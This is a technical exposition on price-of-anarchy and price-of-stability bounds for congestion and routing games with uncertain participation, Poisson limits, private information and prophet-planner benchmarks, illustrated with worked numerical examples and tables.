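Syrgkanis (2015), in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, extended the logarithmic bound to games in which each player privately learns which points they need to connect. The benchmark is a planner who knows everyone's needs. The resulting bound is H_n, which comes from the potential, multiplied by the information gap, which is the loss that would remain if players cared only about the social cost but still had to act on private information.

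When players have independent random locations and all want to connect to a common root, the information gap is at most 3. To prove this, Syrgkanis draws an imaginary set of locations from the same distribution and builds the minimum-cost tree that connects them to the root. Each real player then takes the shortest path to this tree. On average, the tree costs as much as the optimal tree for the real players, and the extra paths cost at most twice that amount. The result covers games in which each player enters independently with a known probability, so the best equilibrium in such a game costs at most 3·H_n times a prophet planner's solution.

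When we compare equilibria with an ordinary planner's solution, the information gap disappears, and we can replace H_n with a smaller number. If N is the random number of active players on a link, the link contributes c·E[H_N] to the expected potential and c·P(N ≥ 1) to the expected social cost. With 100 players who are certain to participate, the potential argument gives a bound of H_100 ≈ 5.19. If each participates with probability 0.01, the bound is 1.26, because a link rarely has more than one or two active users.

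Rare participation also removes bad equilibria. Suppose ten players can use either of two links, which cost 10 and 1 to build. If all are certain to participate, they can get stuck on the expensive link, because each pays 1 there and would still pay 1 after switching alone. This equilibrium costs 10 times the optimum. If each participates with probability 0.1, an active player expects to pay about 6.5 on the expensive link and would switch. All ten would stay only if that link cost at most 1.54 times as much as the other.

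### Reaching the better equilibrium

When the participation probability p is at most 1/4, steering players to the best equilibrium cannot improve the worst-case guarantee of 4/3. Steering can help most when everyone is certain to travel, improving the guarantee from 2.5 to 1.58.

A planner can steer players by publishing default routes. Syrgkanis interprets the best equilibrium as the best set of defaults that no player wants to abandon. In a Bernoulli game, the planner can publish these routes once, without knowing who will travel on a given day.

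The planner does not have to find the best equilibrium. As Christodoulou and Koutsoupias observed for known demand, the proof works for any equilibrium whose potential is no higher than that of the optimum. A planner can therefore recommend the optimal routes and let players switch one at a time whenever this lowers their expected cost. Each switch lowers the potential, so the players end up in an equilibrium whose cost is at most PoS(p) times that of the optimum.

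Recommendations are more effective when players ignore small savings. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that the PoS is at most 1.49 when everyone is certain to travel and nobody switches unless their current cost exceeds the new cost by more than 10%. This reluctance to switch also keeps players on bad routes, which raises the PoA to 2.89. At the optimum, no player can reduce their cost by more than half by switching routes. This holds for every participation probability because, with affine costs, the expected delay that an active player causes others never exceeds that player's own expected cost.

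Without any planner, small random mistakes may lead players to a good equilibrium. Suppose one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders their route and usually picks the one with the lowest cost. As mistakes become rarer, the long-run outcomes are the profiles that minimise the potential. *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (2015) describes a version of the PoA restricted to these profiles. For Bernoulli games with affine costs, this ratio equals PoS(p), because the upper bound applies to every minimiser of the potential and the worst games have only one equilibrium.

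This result depends on players moving one at a time. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, allowed several players to reconsider at once in games where each job chooses one of m identical machines and the social cost is the load of the fullest machine. If three equal jobs use two machines, two of them share a machine, and either could switch without being worse off. If both switch together, all three jobs end up on the same machine. With many jobs, the long-run outcomes include profiles whose social cost is almost m times the optimum. When jobs move one at a time, the ratio is at most 3/2. Commuters who all react to yesterday's traffic may be closer to the simultaneous case, where even the PoA offers no guarantee because the long-run outcomes need not be equilibria.

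## Many travellers, each unlikely to travel

When the participation probability p is at most 1/4, both worst-case ratios equal 4/3, the value for continuous traffic. They match roughly because a large crowd of players who rarely travel behaves like a continuous flow. This flow cannot be the one in Wardrop's model of the same network, because the bypass network comes arbitrarily close to 4/3 with purely linear costs, for which continuous traffic has a PoA of 1.

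The answer depends on whether each player has a tiny load and always travels, or has a full unit of load and travels with a tiny probability. Cominetti (2020) distinguishes these two cases in *Large Congestion Games*. As the number of players grows, each kind of game approaches a continuous model, but the two models have different link costs.

### Small loads and small probabilities

Suppose that n players choose between two identical links by tossing a fair coin, and that the expected total load is d.

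If each player has weight d/n and always travels, the load on a link is d/n times the number of players who choose it. Its mean is d/2 and its variance is d²/(4n), which approaches zero as n grows. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the load has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.16. In the limit, the load is 5, as in the Wardrop equilibrium.

If each player instead has weight 1 and travels with probability d/n, the mean load is still d/2, but the variance is also close to d/2. With the same numbers, the standard deviation is 2.2 and stays near that value as n grows. The load's distribution approaches a Poisson distribution. A Poisson variable X with mean x equals k with probability e^(−x)·x^k/k!, and its variance is also x.

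The cost to an individual traveller differs too. A player with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to a link with load x and pays c(x). A player with weight 1 adds a whole unit to the load and meets a Poisson number of others, so the expected cost is

c̃(x) = E[c(1 + X)], where X is Poisson with mean x.

We can call this the Poisson cost of the link. For an affine cost ax + b, it is a(1 + x) + b, so the cost x becomes 1 + x. This agrees with the formula for finite games. If m players have chosen a link, an active player on it expects a load of 1 − p + pm, which tends to 1 + x as p goes to 0 with the mean load pm fixed at x. For the cost x², the Poisson cost is 1 + 3x + x².

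The extra terms also account for fluctuations in traffic. If the load X is Poisson with mean x, an average of x travellers each incur a cost of c̃(x), and the product x·c̃(x) equals the expected social cost E[X·c(X)]. When c(x) = x, this is x² + x, where the second term is the variance of the load.

The Poisson cost has a constant term even when the original cost is purely linear, so selfish routing can be inefficient, as in finite Bernoulli games.

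### The same network with both kinds of player

In Pigou's network with link costs x and 2 and a total demand of 1, the first link never costs more than 1 when loads are small, so everyone uses it. The social cost is then 1, which is also the minimum, so the PoA is 1.

With small probabilities, the limiting costs of the two links are 1 + x and 2. Everyone still uses the first link, but each traveller's cost is now 2. If a planner sends a fraction x of the traffic to the first link, the cost is x(1 + x) + 2(1 − x). This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 7/4, so the PoA is 2/(7/4) = 8/7.

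Changing from small loads to small probabilities can also remove inefficiency. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2023) shows this on the Braess's paradox network, where each outer route has one link with cost x and one with cost 1, and a free shortcut connects the two routes. With small loads and a total demand of 1, almost everyone takes the shortcut, and the PoA is close to 4/3. With small probabilities, nobody takes it, because it replaces a link with constant cost 1 by a second congestible link, which costs an active player at least 1 even when nobody else is there. The traffic splits between the two outer routes, which is optimal.

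The table gives the PoA for n identical players, including equilibria in which players randomise. Each player has weight 1/n in the columns for small loads and participation probability 1/n in the columns for small probabilities.

| Number of players | Pigou, small loads | Pigou, small probabilities | Braess, small loads | Braess, small probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.125 |
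| 10 | 1 | 1.118 | 1.333 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.140 | 1.333 | 1.002 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.143 | 1.333 | 1 |

To get from 8/7 to 4/3 in Pigou's network, we need more travellers. With an expected demand of d and a constant cost of 1 + d, the game is the limit of the larger Pigou network with random travellers, and its PoA is

(4 + 4d)/(4 + 3d),

which tends to 4/3 as d grows.

The constant link can be replaced with M parallel links, each with cost (1 + d)x, so that the network has purely linear costs. In Wardrop's model, the PoA is then 1 for every M. With small participation probabilities, the M links together act like the constant link as M grows, much as the private links do in the bypass network, and the PoA again tends to (4 + 4d)/(4 + 3d).

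If costs are affine, the limiting ratio cannot exceed 4/3, because the corresponding Poisson costs are also affine and Roughgarden and Tardos's bound applies to them. The theorem for Bernoulli games is stronger, since it guarantees the 4/3 bound for every p up to 1/4 and any number of players.

### When equilibria converge

Cominetti and colleagues proved that these limits hold on every network. They keep the network, the link costs and the set of origin-destination pairs fixed, and let the number of players tend to infinity.

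The theorem for small loads allows players to have different weights, but it assumes that the largest weight tends to 0 and that the total weight on each origin-destination pair tends to a finite limit. It also requires link costs to be continuous and nondecreasing. For any sequence of equilibria of these games, pure or mixed, the expected loads stay bounded, and whenever they converge along a subsequence, their limit is a Wardrop equilibrium for the original costs. The actual loads then converge to the same constants.

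The main step of the proof bounds the variance of a link's load. If player i has weight w_i, this variance is at most a quarter of the sum of the squares w_i². That sum is at most the largest weight times the total weight, so it tends to 0. A player's own effect on the load also vanishes, so the Nash condition becomes Wardrop's.

The theorem for small probabilities assumes that every player has weight 1, the largest participation probability tends to 0, and the expected number of travellers on each origin-destination pair tends to a finite limit. It also requires that costs not grow too fast, which allows polynomial and exponential costs but excludes factorials. Under these conditions, the expected loads approach Wardrop equilibria for the Poisson costs, and the actual loads approach Poisson variables with those equilibrium loads as their means.

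In the limit, the numbers of travellers on different routes are independent, but the loads on different links may be dependent. For example, if a network has only one route, two consecutive links on it carry the same travellers.

If every link cost is nondecreasing and not constant, the Poisson costs are strictly increasing, so the limiting game has only one set of equilibrium loads and every sequence of equilibria converges to it. This holds even if a link's cost stays flat until, for example, the tenth traveller arrives, because a Poisson load with any positive mean has a positive probability of exceeding ten.

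For both kinds of small player, the social costs along every sequence of equilibria also tend to the equilibrium cost of the continuous game, and the minimum social cost tends to that game's minimum. The PoA and the PoS therefore approach the same number. In Braess's network with small loads, the PoA is 4/3 and the PoS is 1 with two players, but with 100 players the PoS is already 1.327.

For polynomial costs of degree at most D, the Poisson costs are polynomials of the same degree with nonnegative coefficients. The limiting PoA on any fixed network is therefore at most the bound for continuous traffic. Cominetti and colleagues conjecture that, for each degree, this bound holds whenever the participation probability p is below some positive threshold, as it does below 1/4 for affine costs. The convergence theorem does not prove this, because it applies to one network at a time and the required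 p could be smaller for each new network.

### How good the approximation is

The same work gives error bounds for finite games. Suppose that all costs are affine with slopes between a_min > 0 and a_max, the expected number of travellers is d, no route has more than κ links, and no player travels with probability above p. For the load on any link, the general bound then simplifies to

distance from the Poisson limit ≤ p + √(2κdp · a_max/a_min).

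The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. The limit is the continuous game with the same expected demand. If the demand differs, the bound has another term, proportional to the square root of the difference. For small loads, the root-mean-square error has a similar bound, proportional to the square root of the largest weight.

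These guarantees can be very pessimistic. On two identical links with cost x and an average of two travellers, the bound is 0.21 when p = 0.01 and falls to 0.02 only when p is as low as 0.0001. But if every player chooses between the links by tossing a fair coin, then at p = 0.01 each player uses a given link with probability 0.005, and the distance is at most 0.005 by a standard result on Poisson approximation.

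The bound also grows without limit as the smallest slope β tends to 0, so it does not cover networks with constant links, such as Pigou's. Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable, because when costs are nearly flat, moving a lot of traffic changes them very little. An arrangement can then satisfy the equilibrium condition for finitely many players and still be far from the continuous equilibrium. Cominetti and colleagues constructed a network in which the error in the loads grows in proportion to 1/β as β tends to 0.

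Real traffic looks more like the Poisson limit than a constant flow. Cominetti and colleagues plot ten-minute vehicle counts from a Dublin road on Thursday mornings over two years, and the histograms are close to Poisson distributions with the same means. Small participation probabilities are also natural here, because any particular driver is unlikely to pass during a given ten minutes.

On a road with a mean load of 100, the choice of limit matters mainly when the cost rises steeply with load. The Poisson cost exceeds the ordinary cost by 1% if the cost function is x and by about 10% if it is x⁴. At a mean load of 1, the Poisson cost is twice the ordinary cost even when the cost function is x.

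### Poisson games

Roger Myerson introduced Poisson games in 1998, mainly to analyse large elections. In these games, the number of players of each type is an independent Poisson random variable. Players know the means but not who else is taking part, and all players of the same type use the same strategy, which may be random. In a routing game, a type is an origin-destination pair.

In a Poisson game, a participating player has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outside observer has about the total number. Myerson called this property environmental equivalence and proved that only Poisson games have it exactly. In a Bernoulli game with n players, an observer expects np travellers, while an active player expects (n − 1)p others. The difference is p, which goes to zero in the Poisson limit.

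A type's flow on a route is its expected demand multiplied by the fraction of its players who choose that route. Cominetti and colleagues proved that the players' strategies are an equilibrium of the Poisson game exactly when these flows are a Wardrop equilibrium of the continuous game with costs c̃. We can therefore find an equilibrium for a random number of whole travellers by minimising a convex function, as in ordinary continuous traffic.

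Myerson defined Poisson games directly, without deriving them from finite games. The convergence theorem provides that derivation for routing games. A companion theorem extends it to other games with bounded costs in which a player's cost depends on how many players of each type choose each action.

### A fixed number of players

In all these limits, the number of players n grows as their participation probabilities fall. If n stays fixed instead, travellers eventually almost never meet, and the PoA tends to 1.

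Cominetti and colleagues proved this for the worst case over all networks with n players. They assume that, for some constant σ, every cost function c in the class satisfies c(k) ≤ σ·c(1) for all loads k up to n. Polynomials of degree at most D with nonnegative coefficients satisfy this condition with σ = n^D. The proof uses the fact that an active player is alone with probability at least (1 − p)^n, so the expected cost of every link approaches c(1) as p tends to 0, whichever routes the others have chosen.

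For affine costs, a direct calculation gives a simple bound. An active player meets at most (n − 1)p others on average, so the expected cost of any link lies between c(1) and [1 + (n − 1)p]·c(1). The smoothness condition then holds with λ = 1 + (n − 1)p and μ = 0, which gives

PoA ≤ 1 + (n − 1)p.

The condition on σ rules out links that cost nothing for a lone traveller but something for two. Suppose every link has cost x − 1. Travellers then incur a cost only when they share a link, and if they all have the same participation probability p, every expected cost is proportional to p². This factor cancels from the ratio, so the PoA is the same at p = 0.001 as at p = 1.

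The order of the limits matters because the expected number of travellers, np, can have different limits as p falls. In the larger Pigou network with random travellers, the ratio tends to 1 if np tends to 0, to (4 + 4d)/(4 + 3d) if np tends to a positive number d, and to 4/3 if np tends to infinity.

PoA(p) stays at 4/3 as p tends to 0 because, however small p is, PoA(p) is the worst case over a set of games that includes some with far more than 1/p players. If we fix the number of players n first, a small enough p excludes such games. For example, when 20 players each travel with probability 0.01, the PoA is at most 1.19 on any network with affine costs.

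## Private information and correlated participation

In a Bernoulli game, a traveller knows where all the other players would go and is unsure only which of them will travel. Real drivers usually know less. A driver knows their own destination but not other people's, and a haulage firm knows how many trucks it is sending today but not how many its competitors are sending. Game theorists call this private information the player's type.

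The players' types follow a joint probability distribution, called the prior, that everyone knows. Each player sees only their own type before choosing a route, so a strategy is a rule that assigns a route to each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player of any type can lower their expected cost by changing route, given what they can infer about the others from their own type. A type with the same origin and destination can represent staying at home, since it has no cost and adds no load. Bernoulli games are the special case in which each player has two types, one that travels and one that stays at home, and the players' types are independent.

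### Imagining the other players

In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, Roughgarden (2014) proved that the bound of 5/2 for affine costs still holds when trips are private, provided that different players' types are independent. The theorem compares the expected cost of an equilibrium with the expected cost of o(θ), where θ lists every player's type and o(θ) is the routing that minimises the social cost for those types. This benchmark is demanding because only a planner who knows every player's type could implement it.

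The usual smoothness proof considers each player switching from their equilibrium route to their route in the optimum. When types are private, a player cannot make this switch, because their route in the optimum o(θ) depends on types they do not know. In Roughgarden's proof, the player instead samples types for all the others from the prior, computes the optimal routing for their own type and the sampled ones, and takes their own route in that routing. In equilibrium, this switch cannot lower the player's expected cost.

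Let θ now consist of player i's real type and the imaginary types of the others, and let θ′ contain the others' real types. Player i's entry in θ′ plays no part in the argument, so we can fill it with a fresh draw. If types are independent, θ and θ′ are then two independent draws from the prior. With s for the equilibrium strategies, the equilibrium condition is

expected cost of player i ≤ E[C_i(o_i(θ), s_−i(θ′))].

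The same pair of draws works for every player, so we can add these inequalities and bound the sum separately for each pair θ and θ′. This requires a stronger form of smoothness. For all type lists θ and θ′, and every routing r that is possible for θ′,

Σ_i C_i(o_i(θ), r_−i) ≤ λ·C(o(θ)) + μ·C(r).

Unlike ordinary smoothness, which compares two routings of the same trips, this inequality allows the trips to differ. Routing games still satisfy it because the proof for affine costs depends only on the number of players on each link, not on their destinations. If a link carries m players in o(θ) and n in r, the inequality m(n + 1) ≤ (5/3)m² + (1/3)n² applies as before.

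Setting r = s(θ′) and taking expected values gives

E[C(s)] ≤ (5/3)·E[C(o)] + (1/3)·E[C(s)],

and therefore a ratio of at most 5/2.

Independence matters because it means player i's own type carries no information about the others' real types. With correlated types, θ′ would depend on θ_i in each player i's inequality, so no single pair of draws would work for all the players.

The bound is tight, since known trips are the special case in which each player has one possible type. The same argument works for other cost functions, with their own values of λ and μ. Independent private information about trips therefore never raises the worst-case ratio. For Bernoulli games, the 5/2 bound is weaker than the p-dependent bounds of Cominetti and colleagues, but it holds against a prophet planner.

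*Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) extends most of these smoothness bounds to games with a mediator, such as a navigation service that asks drivers for their destinations and recommends routes. The bounds cover equilibria in which no driver gains by lying to the service or ignoring its advice. The service must also have been able to produce the same recommendations without the reports, by drawing a complete strategy for each driver in advance. Drivers who repeatedly adjust their reports and choices by a suitable learning rule approach such an equilibrium. These bounds, too, assume independent types.

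### Private amounts of traffic

Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, independently found the same stronger condition, called it universal smoothness, and applied it to players with private amounts of traffic. Each player must send all their traffic along one route, and the social cost weights each player's delay by the amount they send.

Suppose a link carries a total amount y in the optimal routing for one type list and x in an equilibrium routing for another. A player who switches to the link adds their own traffic, which is at most y. The link therefore satisfies universal smoothness if

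y·c(x + y) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x).

For the cost c(x) = x, this becomes xy ≤ (λ − 1)y² + μx², which holds for all x and y exactly when 4(λ − 1)μ ≥ 1. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is smallest at μ = (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.31 and λ ≈ 1.81, where it equals (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618. The bound is the same when the amounts of traffic are known. It exceeds 5/2 because amounts need not be whole numbers and a switching player may add more than one unit.

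Roughgarden also obtained this bound and showed that it still holds when both trips and amounts are private. A player's amount may then depend on their destination, as long as different players' types are independent.

Syrgkanis proved that ordinary smoothness, meaning smoothness for each fixed list of types, is enough when a player's type affects their own costs but not the routes open to them or the costs of others. A private dislike of motorways is one example. The proof uses the equilibrium condition a second time, to show that no player can gain by acting as if they had a different type. This step fails for private destinations, because a driver who needs to reach the airport cannot take a route to the harbour. It also fails for private amounts of traffic, because each player must send exactly the amount they have.

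### When types are correlated

Roughgarden also constructed routing games with correlated types in which the ratio is unbounded. There are n players, where n is a perfect square, and n + √n links with cost x. Each day, √n randomly chosen links are open to everyone, and each player gets exclusive use of one of the other n links. Players know which √n + 1 links are open to them, but not which one is exclusively theirs. Each possible set of √n + 1 open links has its own origin and destination, connected to those links by zero-cost links, so a player's type is an origin-destination pair.

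A planner who knows all the types sends each player over their exclusive link, for a total cost of n. To a player, however, all the open links look alike. If everyone else chooses at random among their open links, every open link has the same expected cost to the player, so random choice is an equilibrium. A player who lands on a shared link meets (n − 1)/(√n + 1) = √n − 1 others on average and has an expected cost of √n. Averaging over shared and exclusive links, the expected cost per player is

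(n + 1)/(√n + 1).

The planner's cost per player is 1, so this is also the ratio. It is about 9.2 for 100 players and 99 for 10,000.

These games satisfy the stronger smoothness condition with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the only missing assumption is that players' types are independent. It does not help a player to imagine the others' types and choose the link they would be assigned in the resulting optimum. Each of the player's open links is equally likely to be the exclusive one, so this amounts to choosing an open link at random, which the player was already doing.

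### Correlated participation

If the private information is only about who travels, correlation does much less harm. *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand* (Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder, 2019) fixes each player's trip and allows any probability distribution over the set of travellers. Participation may be independent across players, or it may be correlated, as when a snowstorm keeps many of them at home. For affine costs, the expected social cost of every equilibrium is still at most 5/2 times the minimum that an ordinary planner can achieve.

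The proof averages the smoothness inequality over sets of travellers, as in the proof for players with different participation probabilities. The averaging does not require independence, because the planner assigns each player one route for all occasions, and a player can switch to that route without knowing or guessing anything about the others.

A traveller in this model must still account for what their own travel reveals about how many others are travelling. Suppose ten players travel together with probability 0.1 and otherwise all stay at home. An outside observer expects one traveller, but anyone who travels knows that the other nine are travelling too. In a Bernoulli game with the same probabilities, a traveller expects only 0.9 others.

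The same example shows that correlation can cancel the benefit of random participation. If everyone travels together with probability p, every expected cost is p times what it would be if everyone always travelled, so the PoA doesn't change. The worst-case PoA is therefore 5/2 for every p > 0, whereas with independent participation it falls to 4/3 once p is at most 1/4.

Correa and colleagues proved a similar theorem for continuous traffic made up of groups whose members all travel or all stay home. For affine costs the bound is 4/3, again for any correlation between groups and relative to a planner who must fix the routes in advance.

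### Why the two results do not conflict

Roughgarden's games differ in three ways from the games with correlated participation studied by Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder. In Roughgarden's games, a strategy specifies a route for each possible trip, a player's type can carry detailed information about the other players, and the planner knows everyone's type. In the games with correlated participation, a strategy is a single route, a traveller learns only that they are travelling, and the planner chooses routes before learning who will travel.

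Only the difference between the planners is essential. We can remove the other two by treating each type of each person as a separate player, which Fujii describes as a standard way to turn a game with private types into one without them. A person with five possible trips becomes five players with one trip each, exactly one of whom travels on any day. These players' participation is strongly correlated, but the theorem for correlated participation allows that. The equilibria are the same in both games because each player in the new game has the same information as the corresponding type in the old one.

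The bound of 5/2 therefore also holds for private trips with arbitrary correlation, if the planner must give each player a rule that depends only on that player's own type. In Roughgarden's example with 100 players, the equilibrium costs about 918 and the fully informed planner's routing costs 100. By the bound, the best set of rules costs at least 918/2.5 ≈ 367. So even if every player wanted to minimise the social cost, acting on private information alone would raise it by a factor of at least 3.67. Selfishness adds a further factor of at most 2.5.

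Correlated participation is also harmful when the planner has more information. Correa and colleagues gave an example in which the ratio is unbounded against a planner who adapts routes to who travels.

The loss from acting on private information is the same quantity as the information gap in network design games. *The power of mediators* (2025) calls it the strategy representability gap and studies it in games where players contribute to a common welfare with diminishing returns. In some of these games with correlated types, even the best strategies achieve only a fraction of order 1/√n of the welfare that a fully informed planner could achieve, and no equilibrium can do better.

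*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (Rogers and Roth, 2013) describes a mediator that asks players for their types and suggests routes, but cannot verify the reports or enforce the suggestions. The mediator simulates players switching routes one after another, limits how often each player switches, and adds noise to the traffic counts. One player's report therefore has little effect on the routes suggested to the others, and a player gains almost nothing by lying. If no single player has much effect on anyone else's costs, reporting honestly and following the suggestions is an approximate equilibrium for any prior, including correlated ones. The resulting routes are close to an equilibrium of the game with known types, where the price of anarchy for affine costs is at most 5/2. The approximation error is additive, so this bound is useful only if the error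 is small compared with the optimal cost.

### Unknown traffic on parallel links

Two earlier models cover routing on parallel links with private information. *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information* (Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, 2006) models n players, each of whom sends a private amount of traffic over one of m links. The delay on a link is its total traffic divided by its capacity.

Routing games in which players have different amounts of traffic may have no pure equilibrium, but they always have one when costs are affine. Gairing and colleagues proved this for private amounts on any network, even when types are correlated. Suppose one player's type has traffic w, another's has traffic w′, and the two types occur together with probability p. On a link with cost ax + b, the delay that either player causes the other, multiplied by the delayed player's traffic and by p, is a·w·w′·p.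 This symmetry makes it possible to construct a potential function. When one type switches routes, the potential changes by twice the product of the type's probability, its traffic and the change in its expected cost.

On identical links with independent types, a simple procedure finds an equilibrium. It replaces each player's traffic with its expected value, goes through the players from largest to smallest, and assigns each to the link with the least expected traffic so far. Each player can use their assigned link whatever their actual traffic is, because their type reveals nothing about the other players' traffic.

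With unequal links, a player's best choice may depend on their type. Suppose one link has capacity 1 and another has 5. One player always has traffic 10, and the other has traffic 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the only pure equilibrium, the large player takes the fast link. If the other player has traffic 1, they face a delay of 1 on the slow link and 11/5 on the fast one, so they choose the slow link. If they have traffic 5, the delays are 5 and 3, so they choose the fast link.

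Gairing and colleagues also bounded the PoA on identical links, comparing equilibria with the best possible strategies rather than the optimum for the realised amounts. They used the sum of the players' expected delays as one measure of social cost. In equilibrium, a player's expected delay is at most the average they would face across the m links. This average is their own expected traffic plus 1/m of everyone else's. If the total expected traffic is W, adding over players gives at most

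W + (n − 1)W/m.

Each player's delay is at least their own traffic, so the sum of delays is at least W under any strategies. The PoA is therefore at most (m + n − 1)/m, or 5.5 for ten players on two links. The bound of 2.618 does not apply because this sum does not weight delays by traffic. A planner can put many small players together on a link away from the large ones, while in the worst equilibrium everyone chooses a link at random and small players often share one with large players.

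Games with known traffic already come arbitrarily close to this bound, so private information does not increase it. Private information does matter if social cost is the largest expected delay of any player. The worst ratio is then 2 − 1/m with known traffic but again (m + n − 1)/m with private traffic, so for ten players on two links it rises from 1.5 to 5.5. The bad examples have players whose traffic is usually light but occasionally very heavy. A planner can reserve one link for the heavy loads, which keeps them from delaying players with light traffic.

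### Unknown link capacities

In *Network Uncertainty in Selfish Routing*, Georgiou, Pavlides and Philippou studied the opposite case, where everyone knows the amounts of traffic but not the capacities of the links. Each player has their own beliefs about the capacities, perhaps from a different source of information. A player's expected delay on a link is the link's load multiplied by the expected value of 1/capacity. If a player thinks a link's capacity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, they treat the link as if its capacity were 1.5, below the average of 2.

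Because players may disagree about which link is faster, the usual potential argument fails. Georgiou and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium exists if there are two links, if there are three players, if all players have equal traffic, or if each player believes all links are equally fast. They conjectured that a pure equilibrium always exists.

Without shared beliefs, there is no agreed expected delay either, so they defined the social cost as the sum or the maximum of the delays that players expect. If each player believes that all links are equally fast but different players believe in different speeds, the PoA for both measures is at most

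(c_max/c_min)·(m + n − 1)/m,

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest capacities that any player assumes. For ten players on two links whose beliefs differ by a factor of at most 2, the bound is 11. The authors suspected that this bound could be improved.

### Random link costs in continuous traffic

Uncertainty about the links is much simpler for continuous traffic if everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose the cost of link e is A_e·x + B_e, where the nonnegative coefficients A_e and B_e are random because of weather or accidents. Travellers know the probabilities but not the actual conditions. *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games* (2020) defines the equilibrium of such a game as a Wardrop equilibrium for the expected link costs, which are

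E[A_e]·x + E[B_e].

These costs are also affine. A flow f chosen without knowledge of the conditions has an expected social cost of

Σ_e f_e·(E[A_e]·f_e + E[B_e]),

which is the ordinary social cost for the expected link costs. A planner who does not know the conditions minimises the same expression. The random game is therefore equivalent to a game with known affine costs, and Roughgarden and Tardos's bound of 4/3 applies. The coefficients of different links may be correlated, since the calculation uses only their expected values. For the same reason, the bound for individual players with shared beliefs remains 5/2.

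Random link costs are easier to handle than random participation because they leave the loads fixed.

The bound does not extend to a planner who knows the conditions. Suppose travellers choose between two parallel links. Each day a coin toss determines which link has cost 0 and which has cost 2, regardless of load. Uninformed travellers have an expected cost of 1 whichever link they use, and an uninformed planner cannot improve on this. An informed planner sends everyone over the free link, so the ratio of the uninformed travellers' expected cost to the cost under the informed planner is infinite.

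Traffic services can give some travellers part of this advantage. In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla (2020) considered a planner who knows the conditions and sends messages or route recommendations to a fixed fraction of travellers, while the rest rely on the prior. They developed a method for choosing the messages that minimise expected social cost, given that travellers follow recommendations only when it is in their interest.

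## Comparison with a planner who knows who travels

PoA(p) and PoS(p) compare equilibria with the routing of an ordinary planner, who does not know who will travel. A prophet knows who will travel before assigning routes. Replacing the ordinary planner with a prophet lowers the benchmark and can raise both ratios. The equilibria stay the same because the players have no new information.

Suppose two players each travel with probability 1/2 and can use two parallel links with costs x and 1.6. An active player on the first link has an expected cost of at most 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, which is less than 1.6, so both players choose that link. One player travels on average, so the expected social cost is 1.5.

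The ordinary planner assigns the players to different links, at an expected social cost of (1/2)·1 + (1/2)·1.6 = 1.3. This is inefficient when only the player on the second link travels, because that player incurs a cost of 1.6 while the first link is empty. A prophet sends a lone traveller over the first link and separates the players only when both travel. Exactly one player travels with probability 1/2, at a cost of 1, and both travel with probability 1/4, at a total cost of 2.6. The prophet's expected social cost is therefore (1/2)·1 + (1/4)·2.6 = 1.15.

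The equilibrium costs 1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15 times the ordinary planner's optimum and 1.5/1.15 ≈ 1.30 times the prophet's.

*Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* gives a version in which the second link costs 1 + p, so that the players are just willing to share the first link at every p. The ratio is (2 + 2p)/(2 + p) for the ordinary planner and (2 + 2p)/(2 + p²) for the prophet. The first ratio rises to 4/3 at p = 1. The second peaks at about 1.37 when p ≈ 0.73, then falls to the same 4/3 at p = 1, because a prophet has no advantage when everyone is certain to travel.

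### Selfishness and missing information

The prophet ratio is a product of two factors:

equilibrium cost / prophet's cost = (equilibrium cost / ordinary planner's cost) × (ordinary planner's cost / prophet's cost).

The second factor is Syrgkanis's information gap, which Alon and colleagues had earlier called Bayesian ignorance. It is never below 1, because a planner who knows who travels can always use the ordinary planner's routes. In the example, the two factors are 1.15 and 1.13, and their product is about 1.30.

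The two factors can change independently. The table keeps the link costs at x and 1.6 and changes only the participation probability.

| Participation probability p | Equilibrium / ordinary | Ordinary / prophet | Equilibrium / prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At p = 0.2 the players rarely both travel, so they both choose the first link, as the ordinary planner would. At p = 0.7 an active player's expected cost on a shared first link would be 1.7, so the players take separate links, which is again what the ordinary planner would choose. The equilibrium does as well as the ordinary planner in both cases, but the prophet still does better.

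*Bayesian Generalized Network Design* (2019) uses the same product to study algorithms, replacing the loss from selfishness with the loss from imperfect computation. It proves that, for its routing problem, some algorithm keeps the product below a bound that depends only on how steeply costs rise with load. Neither factor can be less than 1, so the information gap in that problem is also below this bound.

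### A smoothness condition for the prophet

To bound the prophet ratio over all games, Cominetti and colleagues modified the smoothness condition. Suppose m players choose a link in equilibrium. The number X of them who travel is binomial, with m trials and success probability p. Let k be the number of travellers whom the prophet sends over the link on some particular day. The condition is

k · E[c(1 + X)] ≤ λ · k · c(k) + μ · E[X · c(X)]

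for all whole numbers k and m and every cost function c in the class. Here m counts everyone who has chosen the link, whether or not they travel, but k counts only people who are actually travelling.

A player can imitate the prophet by imagining a random set of other travellers, as in Roughgarden's proof for private trips. On each link of the imitated route, the player meets at most X others. No player gains by this switch in equilibrium, so adding up over players gives

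C(s) ≤ Σ_e E[k_e · c_e(1 + X_e)],

where k_e comes from the imaginary draw and X_e from the real one. The two are independent, so we can apply the smoothness condition to each pair of values of k_e and m_e and then average. The result is

C(s) ≤ λ · (prophet's expected cost) + μ · C(s),

and the prophet ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ).

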